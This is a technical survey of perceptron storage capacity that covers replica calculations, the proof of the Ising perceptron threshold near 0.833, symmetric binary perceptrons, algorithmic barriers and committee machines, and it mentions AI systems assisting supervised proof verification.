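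Tukey's loss is not convex, so the usual theory does not cover it, but its curvature never falls below −0.8, and the proximal map has a bounded slope whenever T < 1.25. The theorem also requires the loss to grow at large errors, so Vilucchio and colleagues add a small cubic term beyond ξ. This term has a negligible effect in practice if its coefficient is small enough. They then compare the squared, Huber, Cauchy and Tukey losses on data where some points are outliers, tuning each loss and the strength of a quadratic penalty to minimize the error. Tukey's loss recovers the target most accurately, and simulations agree closely with the predicted errors. The tuning step lacks a full proof because the theorem covers one choice of parameters at a time.

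## Weights restricted to plus or minus one

With binary weights, the constraints stay the same, but the weight vector must be one of the 2^N corners of a cube. These corners do not form a convex set, and the theorem for non-convex losses also excludes this case. The replica-symmetric (RS) formula still gives the correct capacity threshold at κ = 0, about 0.833, if it is interpreted differently than on the sphere. Werner Krauth and Mézard predicted this value in 1989, but the proof was not completed until 2026.

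### The free entropy for binary weights

V is now the number of solutions, and s(Q) is the logarithm, per weight, of the number of n-tuples of corners with overlap matrix Q. To count these tuples, choose a number R_ab for each pair of replicas and give every n-tuple the factor exp(Σ R_ab w(a)·w(b)), with the sum over pairs a < b. All tuples with overlap matrix Q get the same factor, exp(N Σ R_ab q_ab). The total over all tuples is easy to compute because it splits into N identical sums, one per weight. Dividing this total by the common factor gives an upper bound on the count, and the best choice of R makes the bound exact to leading order:

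s(Q) = min over R of { log Σ_σ exp(Σ_{a<b} R_ab σ_a σ_b) − Σ_{a<b} R_ab q_ab }.

Here σ runs over the 2ⁿ ways to assign a sign to each of the n replicas of a single weight.

Under replica symmetry every q_ab equals q and every R_ab equals a single number r. With S = σ_1 + … + σ_n, the sum over pairs is r(S² − n)/2. The identity exp(rS²/2) = E exp(z√r S), where z is a standard Gaussian number, then separates the replicas:

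Σ_σ exp(r(S² − n)/2) = e^(−nr/2) E[(2 cosh(z√r))ⁿ].

The constraint term is the same as on the sphere. Dividing by n and letting n → 0 gives Krauth and Mézard's free entropy,

F(α, κ) = extr over q and r of { α E log H((u√q + κ)/√(1 − q)) + E log 2cosh(z√r) − r(1 − q)/2 }.

Setting the derivatives with respect to r and q to zero gives two fixed-point equations:

q = E tanh²(z√r),

r = α/(1 − q) · E[(φ(x)/H(x))²], with x = (u√q + κ)/√(1 − q).

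Both equations have a direct meaning in the cavity picture. The constraints push each weight towards +1 or −1, and the total push h_i on weight i is Gaussian with variance r. Weight i equals +1 in a fraction (1 + tanh h_i)/2 of the solutions, so its average is m_i = tanh h_i. The first equation sets q equal to the mean of m_i². The second adds up the pushes from αN patterns and also holds for weights on the sphere. The first holds only for binary weights, because on the sphere the average of weight i is (1 − q)h_i, which gives q = (1 − q)²r.

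Solving the equations at κ = 0 for a perceptron with 1,000 weights gives these values, up to factors that are not exponential in N:

| Patterns | Overlap q | Weights in which two solutions differ | Typical number of solutions | Mean number of solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 391 | 0.25 | 375 | e^404 | e^422 |
| 750 | 0.50 | 250 | e^86 | e^173 |
| 833 | 0.564 | 218 | about 1 | e^116 |

### Zero entropy instead of zero volume

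On the sphere, the threshold is the load at which q reaches 1. The same test is easy to apply here. As q → 1, r grows without limit, and tanh²(z√r) differs from 1 only when z is within about 1/√r of zero. The Gaussian density is nearly constant over such a short range, so

1 − q = E sech²(z√r) ≈ (1/√(2πr)) ∫ sech²(y) dy = √(2/(πr)).

Hence r(1 − q)² → 2/π. The second fixed-point equation gives r(1 − q)² → α E[(u + κ)₊²], and equating the two yields

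α = (2/π) / E[(u + κ)₊²].

This threshold is 2/π times the one for the sphere. At κ = 0 it equals 4/π ≈ 1.27, which is impossible because N binary weights hold only N bits, so they cannot store more than N random labels.

Nakajima (2025), in *Uniqueness of RS Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron*, proved for every κ ≥ 0 that the fixed-point equations have exactly one solution below this load and none at or above it. Stojnic's upper bound for binary weights, derived from Gordon's inequality, is the same number. Nakajima also proved that F tends to −∞ as the load approaches this value. V is a whole number, so a typical value of e^(NF) with F < 0 means that no weights solve the problem. The threshold α⋆ is therefore the load at which F = 0. The fixed point can still exist above α⋆, but it doesn't describe any solutions there.

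At κ = 0 this zero-entropy criterion gives α⋆ ≈ 0.83308, with q ≈ 0.564 and r ≈ 2.58. Two typical solutions still differ in about 22% of their weights there, so the solutions become fewer as α approaches α⋆ but do not converge to a single point. Near the threshold, each additional pattern typically divides the number of solutions by about 3, because dF/dα = E log H(x) ≈ −1.09.

The entropy rules out the q → 1 criterion at every κ ≥ 0, but counting arguments alone do not at larger margins. At κ = 1, for example, the criterion gives 0.331, which is below the first-moment bound of 0.377.

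One can also ask whether a solution with two overlaps would change the answer. Franchini, Concetti and Bardella (2026), in *The Constructive Cavity Method for the Ising Perceptron*, write out the free entropy for one-step replica symmetry breaking (1RSB). If the overlap within clusters tends to 1, so that each cluster shrinks to practically a single weight vector, their expression reduces to

(1/m) { α E log H((u√q + κ)/√(1 − q)) + E log 2cosh(z√r) − r(1 − q)/2 },

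where q is the overlap between clusters, r is a rescaled version of the corresponding push variance, and m lies between 0 and 1. This is the RS formula divided by m. Below α⋆ its extremum over q and r is positive, so the smallest value is at m = 1, where it coincides with F. At α⋆ it vanishes for every m. The RS formula therefore gives the same threshold as a picture in which the solutions are isolated.

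### Why ordinary averages fail

A proof of the threshold has to show that solutions exist below α⋆ and that none exist above it. For many random problems, the first-moment bound and the second-moment method are enough.

At κ = 0 the first-moment bound is 1, well above α⋆. The mean E V weights each data set in proportion to its number of solutions, which favours unusual data sets. The sum of a data set's patterns, with every label set to +1, shows how unusual they are. If some w satisfies all the constraints at κ = 0, the component of each pattern along w/√N is positive, with mean √(2/π). In the data sets that dominate E V, this makes the squared length of the sum larger than usual by a factor of 1 + 2α/π. With 1,000 weights and 800 patterns, the increase is about 51%, which has a probability of about e^(−49). *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* uses the same sum to distinguish ordinary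 data sets from ones constructed around a known solution.

The centre of the solution set is the vector m of averages m_i. It depends on the patterns and lies far from the origin, with squared length about qN. If the patterns are more biased toward one direction than usual, the solutions shift that way and there are exponentially more of them. These rare shifts dominate both E V and E V². If the constraints were symmetric, so that −w solved the problem whenever w did, the centre would be at the origin and ordinary moments would suffice.

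### The first bounds

The first rigorous results, by Kim and Roche in 1998 and Talagrand in 1999, showed that for κ = 0 there is some ε > 0 such that the capacity almost always lies between ε and 1 − ε. Improving on the trivial upper bound of 1 took considerable work. By early 2024 the best explicit upper bound was 0.9963, according to *A note on the capacity of the Binary perceptron* (Altschuler and Tikhomirov, 2024), which lowered it to 0.847.

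Talagrand used a rigorous cavity argument to prove the RS formula for the number of solutions at small loads in the perceptron with margin κ. *Gardner formula for Ising perceptron models at small densities*, by Bolthausen, Nakajima and colleagues, extended the result to a wide class of models in which every pattern multiplies a weight vector's contribution by U(v), where v = w·ξ/√N. The hard constraint is the case where U is 1 for v ≥ κ and 0 otherwise. The paper assumes, among other things, that the average of zU(z) over a Gaussian z is not zero, which excludes symmetric functions U. The proof controls the moving centre with an algorithm, an approach that Ding and Sun had developed for loads close to the threshold.

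### The lower bound of Ding and Sun

*Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (Ding and Sun, 2018) proves, under a numerical condition, that α⋆ is a lower bound on the capacity at κ = 0. The proof first fixes a good approximation to the centre and then computes moments, so that rare shifts of the centre cannot dominate the averages.

The approximation comes from the TAP equations, mean-field equations that Thouless, Philip Anderson and Richard Palmer introduced for a spin glass in 1977.

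For each pattern μ, let ω_μ be the average of v over the solutions of all the other constraints, and let g_μ = g(ω_μ) be the strength of that pattern's push, with g as in the stability calculation for negative margins. The equations are

m_i = tanh h_i, with h_i = (1/√N) Σ_μ ξ_μi g_μ − d m_i,

g_μ = g(ω_μ), with ω_μ = ξ_μ·m/√N − (1 − q) g_μ,

where d = (1/N) Σ_μ g′(ω_μ). The last term in each line is the correction for self-influence.

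Nobody had shown that these equations have a solution for a typical data set, or that the solution is unique, so Ding and Sun iterate them. They start with all m_i equal to √q, compute the pushes, use these to update m, and repeat. This is a form of approximate message passing (AMP). For large N, the entries of h and ω are nearly Gaussian, with variance r for h and q for ω, and after many rounds the vectors hardly change.

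Each round depends on the patterns only through the sums Σ_i ξ_μi m_i and Σ_μ ξ_μi g_μ. Conditional on the results of all rounds, the patterns are still Gaussian, subject to known linear equations, so moments can still be computed. Ding and Sun then count only the solutions whose inner products with the iterates have the values expected of a typical solution. The conditional mean of this truncated count is about e^(NF), the replica-symmetric prediction.

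The conditional mean square of the solution count is a sum over pairs of solutions. For each pair, λ measures how much the two solutions have in common beyond their shared centre. It is 0 if they are otherwise independent and 1 if they coincide. The numerical condition is that an explicit function of λ is negative everywhere except at 0 and 1. If this holds, otherwise independent pairs dominate the sum. The mean square then stays within a constant factor of the squared mean for loads just below α⋆, so solutions exist with positive probability.

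Nakajima and Sun extended a sharp-threshold theorem that Changji Xu had proved for ±1 patterns. Their theorem shows that if the probability of a solution stays above a fixed positive value at some load, it must be near one at every slightly smaller load. The theorem holds whatever the distribution of the pattern entries, so the result for Gaussian patterns also applies to Krauth and Mézard's original model, which had ±1 patterns.

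### Huang's upper bound

Truncation helps only with the lower bound, where showing that solutions exist doesn't require counting all of them. The upper bound requires a proof that no solutions exist, which has to cover every weight vector. After k rounds of AMP, this would mean maximising over all possible inner products between the weight vector and the iterates, and the number of variables grows with k.

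Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, avoided this by reversing the order in which the random objects appear. First choose vectors m and g whose entries have the predicted distributions. Then draw the patterns at random, subject to the condition that m and g solve the TAP equations. This is a planted model, and what it plants is a fixed point of the equations, not a solution of the storage problem. For given m and g, the equations are linear in the patterns:

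ξ_μ·m/√N = ω_μ + (1 − q) g_μ for every μ,

(1/√N) Σ_μ ξ_μi g_μ = h_i + d m_i for every i.

With 1,000 weights and 833 patterns, these are about 1,800 equations for 833,000 Gaussian numbers. The patterns remain Gaussian, and two vectors replace the long list of iterates.

The difficult part is to show that the planted model resembles the real one. Huang proved that for any event A,

P(A) ≤ C · (largest planted probability of A)^(1/2) + e^(−cN),

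where C and c are positive constants and the maximum is over pairs (m, g) with nearly the predicted distributions. An event that is very unlikely in every planted model is therefore unlikely in the real one. Strictly, this holds for slightly smoothed versions of the equations, because the original ones behave badly near the edges of the cube.

The inequality requires that a typical data set have a fixed point of the right form, and that the expected number of such fixed points be close to 1. To prove that such a fixed point exists, Huang shows that the late iterates of AMP nearly solve the equations and that an exact solution lies nearby. That step relies on the curvature of the function whose stationary points are the fixed points, which Huang estimates using Gordon's inequality.

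Uniqueness follows from a counting argument. Let T be the number of suitable fixed points of a data set. Leaving aside a determinant that Huang controls separately, a data set is T times as likely to appear in the planted model, since any of its T fixed points could have been the planted one. AMP gives the same output whichever one was planted, so it reaches the planted point in at most one of the T cases. It therefore succeeds with probability at most 1/E[T]. Huang proved that AMP succeeds in the planted model with probability at least 1 − e^(−cN), so E[T] exceeds 1 by at most an exponentially small amount.

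What remains is a first-moment calculation in the planted model. For a weight vector w, define a₁ = w·h/N and a₂ = w·m/N. Then

w·ξ_μ/√N ≈ (a₂/q) ω_μ + (a₁/r) g_μ + √(1 − a₂²/q) ε_μ,

where the ε_μ are Gaussian noise. The chance that w satisfies all the constraints depends only on a₁ and a₂. Combining it with the number of weight vectors that have these inner products gives an upper bound e^(N S(a₁, a₂)) on their expected contribution.

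Weight vectors distributed around the centre like typical solutions have a₁ = r(1 − q) and a₂ = q. At these values, S equals the RS free entropy F, which is zero at α⋆. If S is nowhere positive, the expected number of solutions at α⋆ is at most e^(δN) for any small δ > 0. At κ = 0, each further pattern halves the expected number of solutions, so at a load α > α⋆ the extra (α − α⋆)N patterns drive this number to zero as N grows.

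### The numerical conditions and their verification in 2026

Huang's result also depended on an unverified condition, that S is never positive, so it did not settle the threshold. Huang proved that the expected maximum of S is a local maximum at κ = 0, and plots suggested that it is the global one. Ding and Sun had checked their one-variable condition with ordinary numerical integration, which has no guaranteed error bounds. *Ising perceptron capacity threshold*, an online table of known bounds, therefore listed the lower bound of 0.833 as conditional. Its only unconditional lower bound was that the capacity is greater than zero.

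In July 2026, Shmalo verified both conditions by interval arithmetic, in which the computer stores a range certain to contain each number instead of a rounded value. If the range for S over a small cell lies entirely below zero, S is negative throughout that cell. Finitely many such checks can therefore prove an inequality on a bounded region.

Huang stated his condition over all real values of two parameters, λ₁ and λ₂, that describe weight vectors. Under this description, a weight with push h has average tanh(λ₁h + λ₂ tanh h). No finite set of cells covers the whole plane of parameter values, so the verification uses a₁ and a₂ as coordinates instead. Because weights are at most 1 in size, |a₁| cannot exceed the mean of |h|, about 1.28, and |a₂| cannot exceed the mean of |tanh h|, about 0.69. The possible pairs (a₁, a₂) form a bounded convex region, and infinite values of λ₁ and λ₂ correspond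 to its edge.

The new coordinates also make the entropy easy to bound. The logarithm, per weight, of the number of weight vectors with given a₁ and a₂ is

min over b₁ and b₂ of { E log 2cosh(b₁h + b₂ tanh h) − b₁a₁ − b₂a₂ }.

Any choice of b₁ and b₂ gives a valid upper bound, so the program can pick good values by non-rigorous optimisation and then certify the resulting inequality for the whole cell. The worst a poor choice can do is make a check fail. About 3,300 cells cover the region outside a small neighbourhood of the maximum.

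S is zero at its maximum, at (1.12, 0.56), so no check there can show that it is strictly negative. Near this point, the proof bounds S from above along each straight ray from the maximum, using a function that starts at zero with zero slope. It certifies that this function is concave, which means the function never rises above zero. Ding and Sun's one-variable condition has a similar difficulty at λ = 0, where certified bounds on the second derivative serve the same purpose.

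Two AI systems, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex, did most of the work. Fable 5 developed the main mathematical steps, including the change of coordinates, and wrote most of the code. Codex audited the proof, repaired parts of the verification and completed the final runs. Shmalo set the goal, supervised the systems and reviewed the mathematics. Cross-checks caught two errors, one of them a wrong sign in a second derivative. Interval arithmetic could not have revealed either error, because it guarantees that the arithmetic is correct but not that the formulas are.

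The threshold at κ = 0 has therefore been proved. The largest number of patterns that a perceptron with N binary weights can store, divided by N, converges in probability to a constant between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600. This holds for Gaussian patterns, ±1 patterns, and patterns whose entries are drawn independently from any other fixed distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and tails no heavier than Gaussian. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, from October 2026, already treats the result as established.

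### Other margins

For κ ≠ 0 the position of the threshold is still conditional. Huang proved that α⋆(κ) is an upper bound for any margin that meets four conditions:

- The fixed-point equations define α⋆(κ) unambiguously.
- The stability condition holds at α⋆(κ), so that AMP converges.
- A further inequality holds that makes the smoothed TAP function concave near the late iterates.
- The two-variable function S is never positive.

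The 2026 verification covers only κ = 0. Ding and Sun's theorem is also for κ = 0, although they use this value in only a few steps.

Nakajima's uniqueness theorem takes care of the first condition for every κ ≥ 0. Nakajima multiplies the second fixed-point equation by (1 − q)² and uses the first to express q through r. The result is

r(1 − q)² = α B(q), with B(q) = (1 − q) E[(φ(x)/H(x))²].

The left-hand side increases with r from 0 to 2/π. Nakajima proves analytically that B decreases as q grows, which is the hard part, with some help from GPT-5 on intermediate steps. Since q also grows with r, the two sides can be equal for at most one value of r. Ding and Sun needed a computer for one step of the corresponding argument at κ = 0.

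Because there is a single fixed point at each load, F has a unique value there. Its derivative with respect to α is E log H(x), which is always negative, so F falls from log 2 at zero load to −∞ and crosses zero exactly once. The load at which it crosses is α⋆(κ). The theorem does not cover negative margins or show that the perceptron's actual capacity equals α⋆(κ).

For some softened constraints, a variational formula from OpenAI gives the free entropy without assuming replica symmetry. It replaces q and r with two functions, then maximizes over one and then minimizes over the other. Franchini and colleagues show that their cavity calculation agrees with this formula when the constraint function U is a positive mixture of exponentials, such as e^(hv) or 2cosh(hv) for a fixed number h. Such functions are never zero, so the hard constraint is not one of them. Franchini and colleagues recover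 Krauth and Mézard's formula by inserting the hard constraint at the end of the calculation, which reproduces the prediction for other margins but does not prove it.

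## Binary weights with two-sided constraints

The solutions of the one-sided binary perceptron gather around a centre that moves with the data, which is why averages of the solution count mislead. Aubin, Perkins and Zdeborová (2019), in *Storage capacity in symmetric binary perceptrons*, removed this difficulty by changing the constraint. Every pattern ξ must now satisfy

|w·ξ|/√N ≤ κ.

The weights are still +1 or −1, and the model is called the symmetric binary perceptron. A larger κ loosens the two-sided constraint but tightens the one-sided one.

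The same problem arises when one splits people into balanced groups. Suppose a clinical trial has 1,000 patients. Each pattern lists one standardised attribute for all of them, and the sign of each weight assigns one patient to one of two groups. With κ = 1, the group totals for every attribute must differ by at most √1000 ≈ 32. A random split misses this target for about 32% of the attributes. Computer scientists use the term "discrepancy minimisation" for the search for the most balanced split. This search fixes α and minimises κ, while the perceptron problem fixes κ and maximises α.

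### The threshold from two averages

If w is a solution, so is −w, which keeps the centre of the solution set at the origin for every data set.

Let p be the probability that a standard Gaussian number lies between −κ and κ. The expected number of solutions is 2^N p^(αN), and the load at which it stops growing is

α_c(κ) = −log 2 / log p.

When κ = 1, p is about 0.683 and α_c is about 0.693/0.382 ≈ 1.816. In the trial with 1,000 patients, a balanced split should exist for up to about 1,816 attributes.

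The first-moment bound shows only that solutions almost never exist above this load. To show that they exist below it, Aubin and colleagues used the second-moment method, P(V > 0) ≥ (E V)²/E V². Here it works on the plain solution count, without the reweighting that negative margins require on the sphere. E V² is the expected number of pairs of solutions. Two weight vectors with overlap q differ in a fraction (1 − q)/2 of their entries, and their values of v = w·ξ/√N are Gaussian numbers with correlation q. Let p₂(q) be the probability that both values lie between −κ and κ. The expected number of pairs with overlap q is then about e^(N S₂(q)), where

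S₂(q) = log 2 + h(q) + α log p₂(q),

h(q) = −((1 + q)/2) log((1 + q)/2) − ((1 − q)/2) log((1 − q)/2).

At q = 0, p₂ = p² and S₂ = 2(log 2 + α log p), which is the exponent of (E V)². The method succeeds if S₂ has its maximum there. At q = 1, the two members of the pair coincide and S₂ = log 2 + α log p. This is half the value at q = 0, so it is smaller whenever it is positive, which is true for every α < α_c. The same holds at q = −1, where the members are mirror images.

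The maximum could also move a short way from zero. For small q,

S₂(q) ≈ S₂(0) − (q²/2) [ 1 − α(E[v² | |v| ≤ κ] − 1)² ].

There is no term linear in q because v averages to zero over the allowed interval. So q = 0 is a local maximum if

α (E[v² | |v| ≤ κ] − 1)² < 1.

This is also the stability condition for the replica-symmetric (RS) solution with q = 0. At κ = 1, the conditional mean of v² is about 0.29, so the condition holds up to α ≈ 1.99, which is above the threshold.

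Aubin and colleagues assumed, based on plots, that S₂ has no higher maximum elsewhere. E V² then exceeds (E V)² only by a constant factor, 1/√(1 − α(E[v² | |v| ≤ κ] − 1)²). At κ = 1 and α = 1.5 this factor is about 2, so a solution exists with probability at least about one half. Under the same assumption, Perkins and Xu (2021), in *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron*, raised this probability to nearly one by adding the constraints one at a time and showing that log V stays within order log N of log E V. Emmanuel Abbe, Shuangping Li and Allan Sly then verified the assumption and proved that V/E V has a log-normal distribution in the limit. The free entropy is therefore log 2 + α log p, the first-moment value, which the RS formula also gives at q = 0.

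### The reversed constraint

Aubin and colleagues also studied the opposite symmetric constraint, |v| ≥ K. The first-moment bound is again −log 2/log p, where p is now the probability that a standard Gaussian number lies outside the interval from −K to K. But the conditional mean of v² now exceeds 1 and grows without limit as K increases, which makes the stability condition much harder to meet. When K exceeds about 0.817, the condition fails before the load reaches the first-moment bound.

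A weight vector with large |v| for every pattern must point in a direction along which the patterns are unusually spread out. Random data have a few such directions by chance. When K is large enough, solutions tend to align with these same directions, so two solutions chosen at random no longer have zero overlap.

At K = 1, for example, q = 0 stops being a maximum at α ≈ 0.430, well below the first-moment bound of 0.604. At K = 1.5 the bound is 0.344, and one-step replica symmetry breaking (1RSB) gives a capacity between 0.33 and 0.34. Aubin and colleagues concluded that the exact value requires full replica symmetry breaking, but did not solve its equations. Symmetry under w → −w therefore does not guarantee that the first-moment bound is exact.

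### Why almost every solution is isolated

Flipping k weights of a solution to the original two-sided problem changes each v by a random amount with standard deviation 2√(k/N). This can violate a constraint only if v was already within about that distance of κ or −κ, as it is for a fraction of order √(k/N) of the patterns. The number of constraints at risk is therefore of order √(kN), and they all still hold with probability about e^(−c√(kN)), where c is a positive constant. There are about e^(k log(eN/k)) ways to choose the k weights, which is too few to offset this low probability when k is a small fraction of N.

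With 1,000 weights, 1,500 patterns and κ = 1, a solution with one given weight flipped still satisfies every constraint with probability about e^(−27), so it is very unlikely that flipping any one of the 1,000 weights gives another solution. The expected number of other solutions at a given distance stays exponentially small until about 5.5% of the weights differ.

This calculation is for a planted solution, where one picks w first and then draws patterns that it satisfies. Planting multiplies the probability of each data set by V/E V, so data sets with many solutions become more likely. In the symmetric model V is rarely much smaller than E V, so an event that is rare enough under planting is also rare for a random solution of ordinary data. Perkins and Xu used this to prove that a typical solution has no other solution within some fixed fraction of N flips. Abbe, Li and Sly also proved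 this, using their log-normal limit. This is the strongest form of frozen 1RSB, with one solution per cluster.

In the one-sided model, V is exponentially smaller than E V and the comparison breaks down. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* avoids this problem with a monotonicity argument. Given a solution w, each further constraint can only reduce V and make another vector w′ less likely to remain a solution. Data sets with large 1/V therefore tend to be ones in which w′ is not a solution, and this correlation helps the proof. To make the argument rigorous, the paper lets the number of constraints follow a Poisson distribution, an idea that came from GPT-6. It proves that all but a fraction e^(−c√N) of the solutions are isolated, for both one-sided and two-sided constraints at every load.

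Solutions stay isolated even when some errors are tolerated. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) reports that the binary perceptron stays frozen at any finite temperature, where each violated constraint carries only a finite penalty. In contrast, many problems whose constraints each involve only a few variables have well-connected solutions at low loads.

### Does replica symmetry hold?

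Aubin and colleagues obtain the correct threshold from the RS formula. Stojnic (2026) writes in *Parametric RDT approach to computational gap of symmetric binary perceptron* that RS predictions do not hold for the same model. Both accept the threshold of 1.816 at κ = 1, so they disagree about what "RS" covers.

As a statement about overlaps, replica symmetry is correct, and it follows from the second-moment calculation without using convexity. Pairs with an overlap away from zero contribute an exponentially small share of E V². Since V is rarely much smaller than E V, nearly all pairs of solutions have an overlap close to zero.

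With two-sided constraints, as with one-sided ones, the solutions do not form the single cluster usually associated with replica symmetry. Aubin and colleagues show that the 1RSB equations have a solution with q₀ = 0 and q₁ = 1 whose free entropy equals the RS value. The threshold depends on how many solutions there are, and one cannot tell from that number whether they are connected.

Stojnic probably has a different calculation in mind, Gardner's criterion that the overlap reaches 1 at capacity. For binary weights with two-sided constraints it gives

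α = (2/π) / E[(|u| − κ)₊²],

where u is a standard Gaussian number. At κ = 1 this is about 4.2, more than twice the true threshold. In his hierarchy of comparison inequalities, the correct value appears only at the second level.

### How algorithms find solutions anyway

Algorithms can solve the one-sided problem at some loads, although physicists took freezing as a sign that it was computationally hard at every load. An algorithm that changes a few weights at a time should have no way to reach an isolated solution. Jeong Han Kim and James Roche proved in 1998 that a procedure based on repeated majority votes succeeds for α < 0.005, and in 2006 Alfredo Braunstein and Riccardo Zecchina found that a message-passing algorithm solved large instances.

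To explain this, Carlo Baldassi and colleagues proposed in 2015 that these algorithms find solutions in rare dense regions, which contribute almost nothing to the total count. The pair exponent S₂ allows for such exceptions. With 1,000 weights, 1,500 patterns and κ = 1, there are about e^121 solutions, and the expected number of pairs that differ in only 1.5% of their weights is about e^91. Close pairs are therefore numerous, but only about one solution in e^30 belongs to one. *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* (2023) notes that the usual 1RSB calculation had found no clusters, while studies of the solutions that algorithms return had found many other solutions nearby.

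Abbe, Li and Sly later proved that, at small loads, a cluster of solutions connected by single-weight flips stretches almost from one side of the cube to the other. An efficient algorithm finds solutions in this cluster.

Two papers also give direct evidence that many algorithms must avoid typical solutions. An algorithm is stable if a slight change in the patterns changes its output only slightly. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) shows that, in the one-sided model with Gaussian patterns, if a stable algorithm finds a solution with probability near one, the probability that this solution is isolated tends to zero. Since almost all solutions are isolated, such an algorithm must find exceptional ones. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (2026) concerns online algorithms, which fix the weights one by one and use only the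 pattern entries for the weights fixed so far.

### Where algorithms stop

Connected clusters alone do not make a problem easy. Abbe, Li and Sly proved that the symmetric model has clusters spanning a fixed fraction of the cube's width at every load below α_c, including loads where no known efficient algorithm works. In *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model*, Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and colleagues (2022) looked instead for an overlap gap, a range of overlaps that no m solutions can all have with one another.

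An overlap gap prevents stable algorithms from finding solutions. As the patterns in a data set are gradually replaced with fresh ones, a stable algorithm's output changes in small steps. With enough such sequences of data sets, some group of outputs must have overlaps in the forbidden range. The gap also applies to solutions of these related data sets, so the outputs in that group cannot all be solutions. *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (2024) points out that the argument puts no limit on the algorithm's running time.

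For small κ, solutions exist up to α ≈ 1/log₂(1/κ), but the best proven algorithm, by Nikhil Bansal and Joel Spencer, finds them only up to a constant times κ². Gamarnik and colleagues proved that stable algorithms fail above a constant times κ² log₂(1/κ). At κ = 0.01, the capacity is about 0.14 patterns per weight, while κ² is 0.0001.

At κ = 1, Gamarnik and colleagues found overlap gaps for pairs of solutions at α = 1.71 and for triples at 1.667. Larger groups with equal overlaps gave weaker bounds. In *Ultrametric OGP* (2026), Stojnic therefore arranged the solutions in a hierarchy of groups within groups, which lowered the bound to 1.6578 with one level of hierarchy and 1.6219 with two. He conjectures that further levels lead to the true limit for efficient algorithms.

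His hierarchy of comparison inequalities points to a similar value. At the seventh level, the January 2026 paper gives 1.6021 and the April paper gives 1.6093, but both predict that the sequence will settle between 1.59 and 1.60. The local entropy method instead counts the solutions within a given distance of an atypical solution to find the load at which the dense regions break up.

| Load at κ = 1 | What happens there | Kind of evidence |
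|---|---|---|
| 1.816 | Solutions disappear | Proof |
| 1.71 | Pairs of solutions have an overlap gap | Upper bound on the onset |
| 1.667 | Triples have an overlap gap | Upper bound on the onset |
| 1.622 | Two-level hierarchies have an overlap gap | Upper bound on the onset |
| 1.59–1.60 | Efficient algorithms stop | Extrapolation |
| 1.58 | Dense regions break up | Replica calculation |

The extrapolation and the local entropy prediction both put the limit about 12% below capacity. The gap seems to be smaller in the one-sided model at κ = 0. *Binary perceptron computational gap* (Stojnic, 2025) reports that the best algorithms reach loads of 0.75 to 0.77, compared with a capacity of 0.833. Stojnic estimates the limit at 0.7764, and the local entropy prediction is 0.77 to 0.78.

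Damien Barbier (2026), in *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable*, counts paths of solutions in which each step changes only a tiny fraction of the weights. In his calculation for the symmetric model, connected solutions exist only below a critical load, where local algorithms can reach them. Since Abbe, Li and Sly proved that some connected clusters exist up to α_c, this critical load must apply only to the kind of path he counts.

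None of these numbers rules out every efficient algorithm. Random systems of linear equations with binary variables can also have frozen solutions, but Gaussian elimination solves them easily. The shortest-path problem also has an overlap gap, despite having well-known fast algorithms.

For one broad class of algorithms the limit now has an exact description. Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, consider algorithms whose output changes by at most a constant multiple of any change in the data, which include many gradient-based methods and approximate message passing. They represent the value of v for a random pattern as the endpoint of a particle that starts at zero and moves randomly from time 0 to time 1. If the particle's volatility σ is always 1, the endpoint is a standard Gaussian number, as it is for weights chosen without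 looking at the data. To keep the endpoint between −κ and κ, the algorithm must vary σ, and its budget at each moment is

E[(σ − 1)²] ≤ (E s)²/α.

Here s is the volatility of another random process, which represents a single weight and must end at +1 or −1. The mean of s² is 1, so the right-hand side is at most 1/α, and a higher load allows less steering. Huang and colleagues proved that these algorithms can produce exactly the distributions of |v| that such a process can reach, up to arbitrarily small errors. They leave the resulting thresholds for the symmetric perceptron to a companion paper. For online algorithms in the one-sided model, *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron* (2026) likewise expresses the exact limit through a control problem.

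## Two-layer networks with many hidden units

A perceptron with real-valued weights has a convex set of solutions unless its margin is negative. Adding a layer of hidden units makes the set non-convex even at κ = 0, the margin used in all the results below. Replica symmetry (RS) then overestimates the capacity, slightly for some networks and without limit for others.

The simplest such network is the tree committee machine. It divides the N inputs into K separate groups and connects each group to one hidden unit. Hidden unit l computes a weighted sum τ_l of its N/K inputs, scaled to have variance 1 for random patterns, and applies an activation function ψ. The network outputs the sign of

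(1/√K) Σ_l c_l ψ(τ_l),

where each c_l is a constant, +1 or −1. Only the N weights of the hidden units can change, and each unit's weight vector has a fixed length. In the fully connected committee machine, every hidden unit receives all N inputs. It therefore has NK weights, and its load is α = P/(NK).

### Why hidden units destroy convexity

If three hidden units each output the sign of τ_l and every c_l = 1, the network's output is a majority vote. A pattern with label +1 might have (τ_1, τ_2, τ_3) = (1, 1, −3) under one weight vector and (−3, 1, 1) under another. Both weight vectors classify it correctly, by two votes to one. Their midpoint gives (−1, 1, −1), which misclassifies it. Rescaling each unit's weights to the required length leaves the signs unchanged, so the pattern is still misclassified.

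The solution set consists of convex pieces. Monasson and Zecchina, in *Weight Space Structure and Internal Representations*, describe each piece by its internal representation, the list of hidden signs for every pattern. Once these signs are fixed, each hidden unit is an ordinary perceptron with known labels, so its solutions form a convex region. With K hidden units and P patterns, half of the 2^K combinations of hidden signs produce the right output for each pattern, so there can be up to 2^((K−1)P) pieces.

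With a majority vote, neighbouring pieces can join because one hidden unit may change sign without changing the output. The parity machine multiplies the hidden signs, so any single change reverses the output, and each piece is cut off from all the others.

RS can still be correct at low loads. For the committee machine with K = 3, Monasson and Zecchina put the onset of replica symmetry breaking (RSB) at α ≈ 1.8 and the one-step (1RSB) capacity at about 3. Below the onset, there are exponentially many pieces of comparable importance, and RS holds for the same reason it does for frozen binary solutions. At higher loads the pieces gather into a few large regions, and RS fails.

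### A capacity above a proven limit

For sign units in a tree, the RS capacity has a simple geometric form. Let D be the distance from a vector of K independent standard Gaussian numbers to the nearest vector with a majority of positive entries. Then

α_RS = 1/E[D²].

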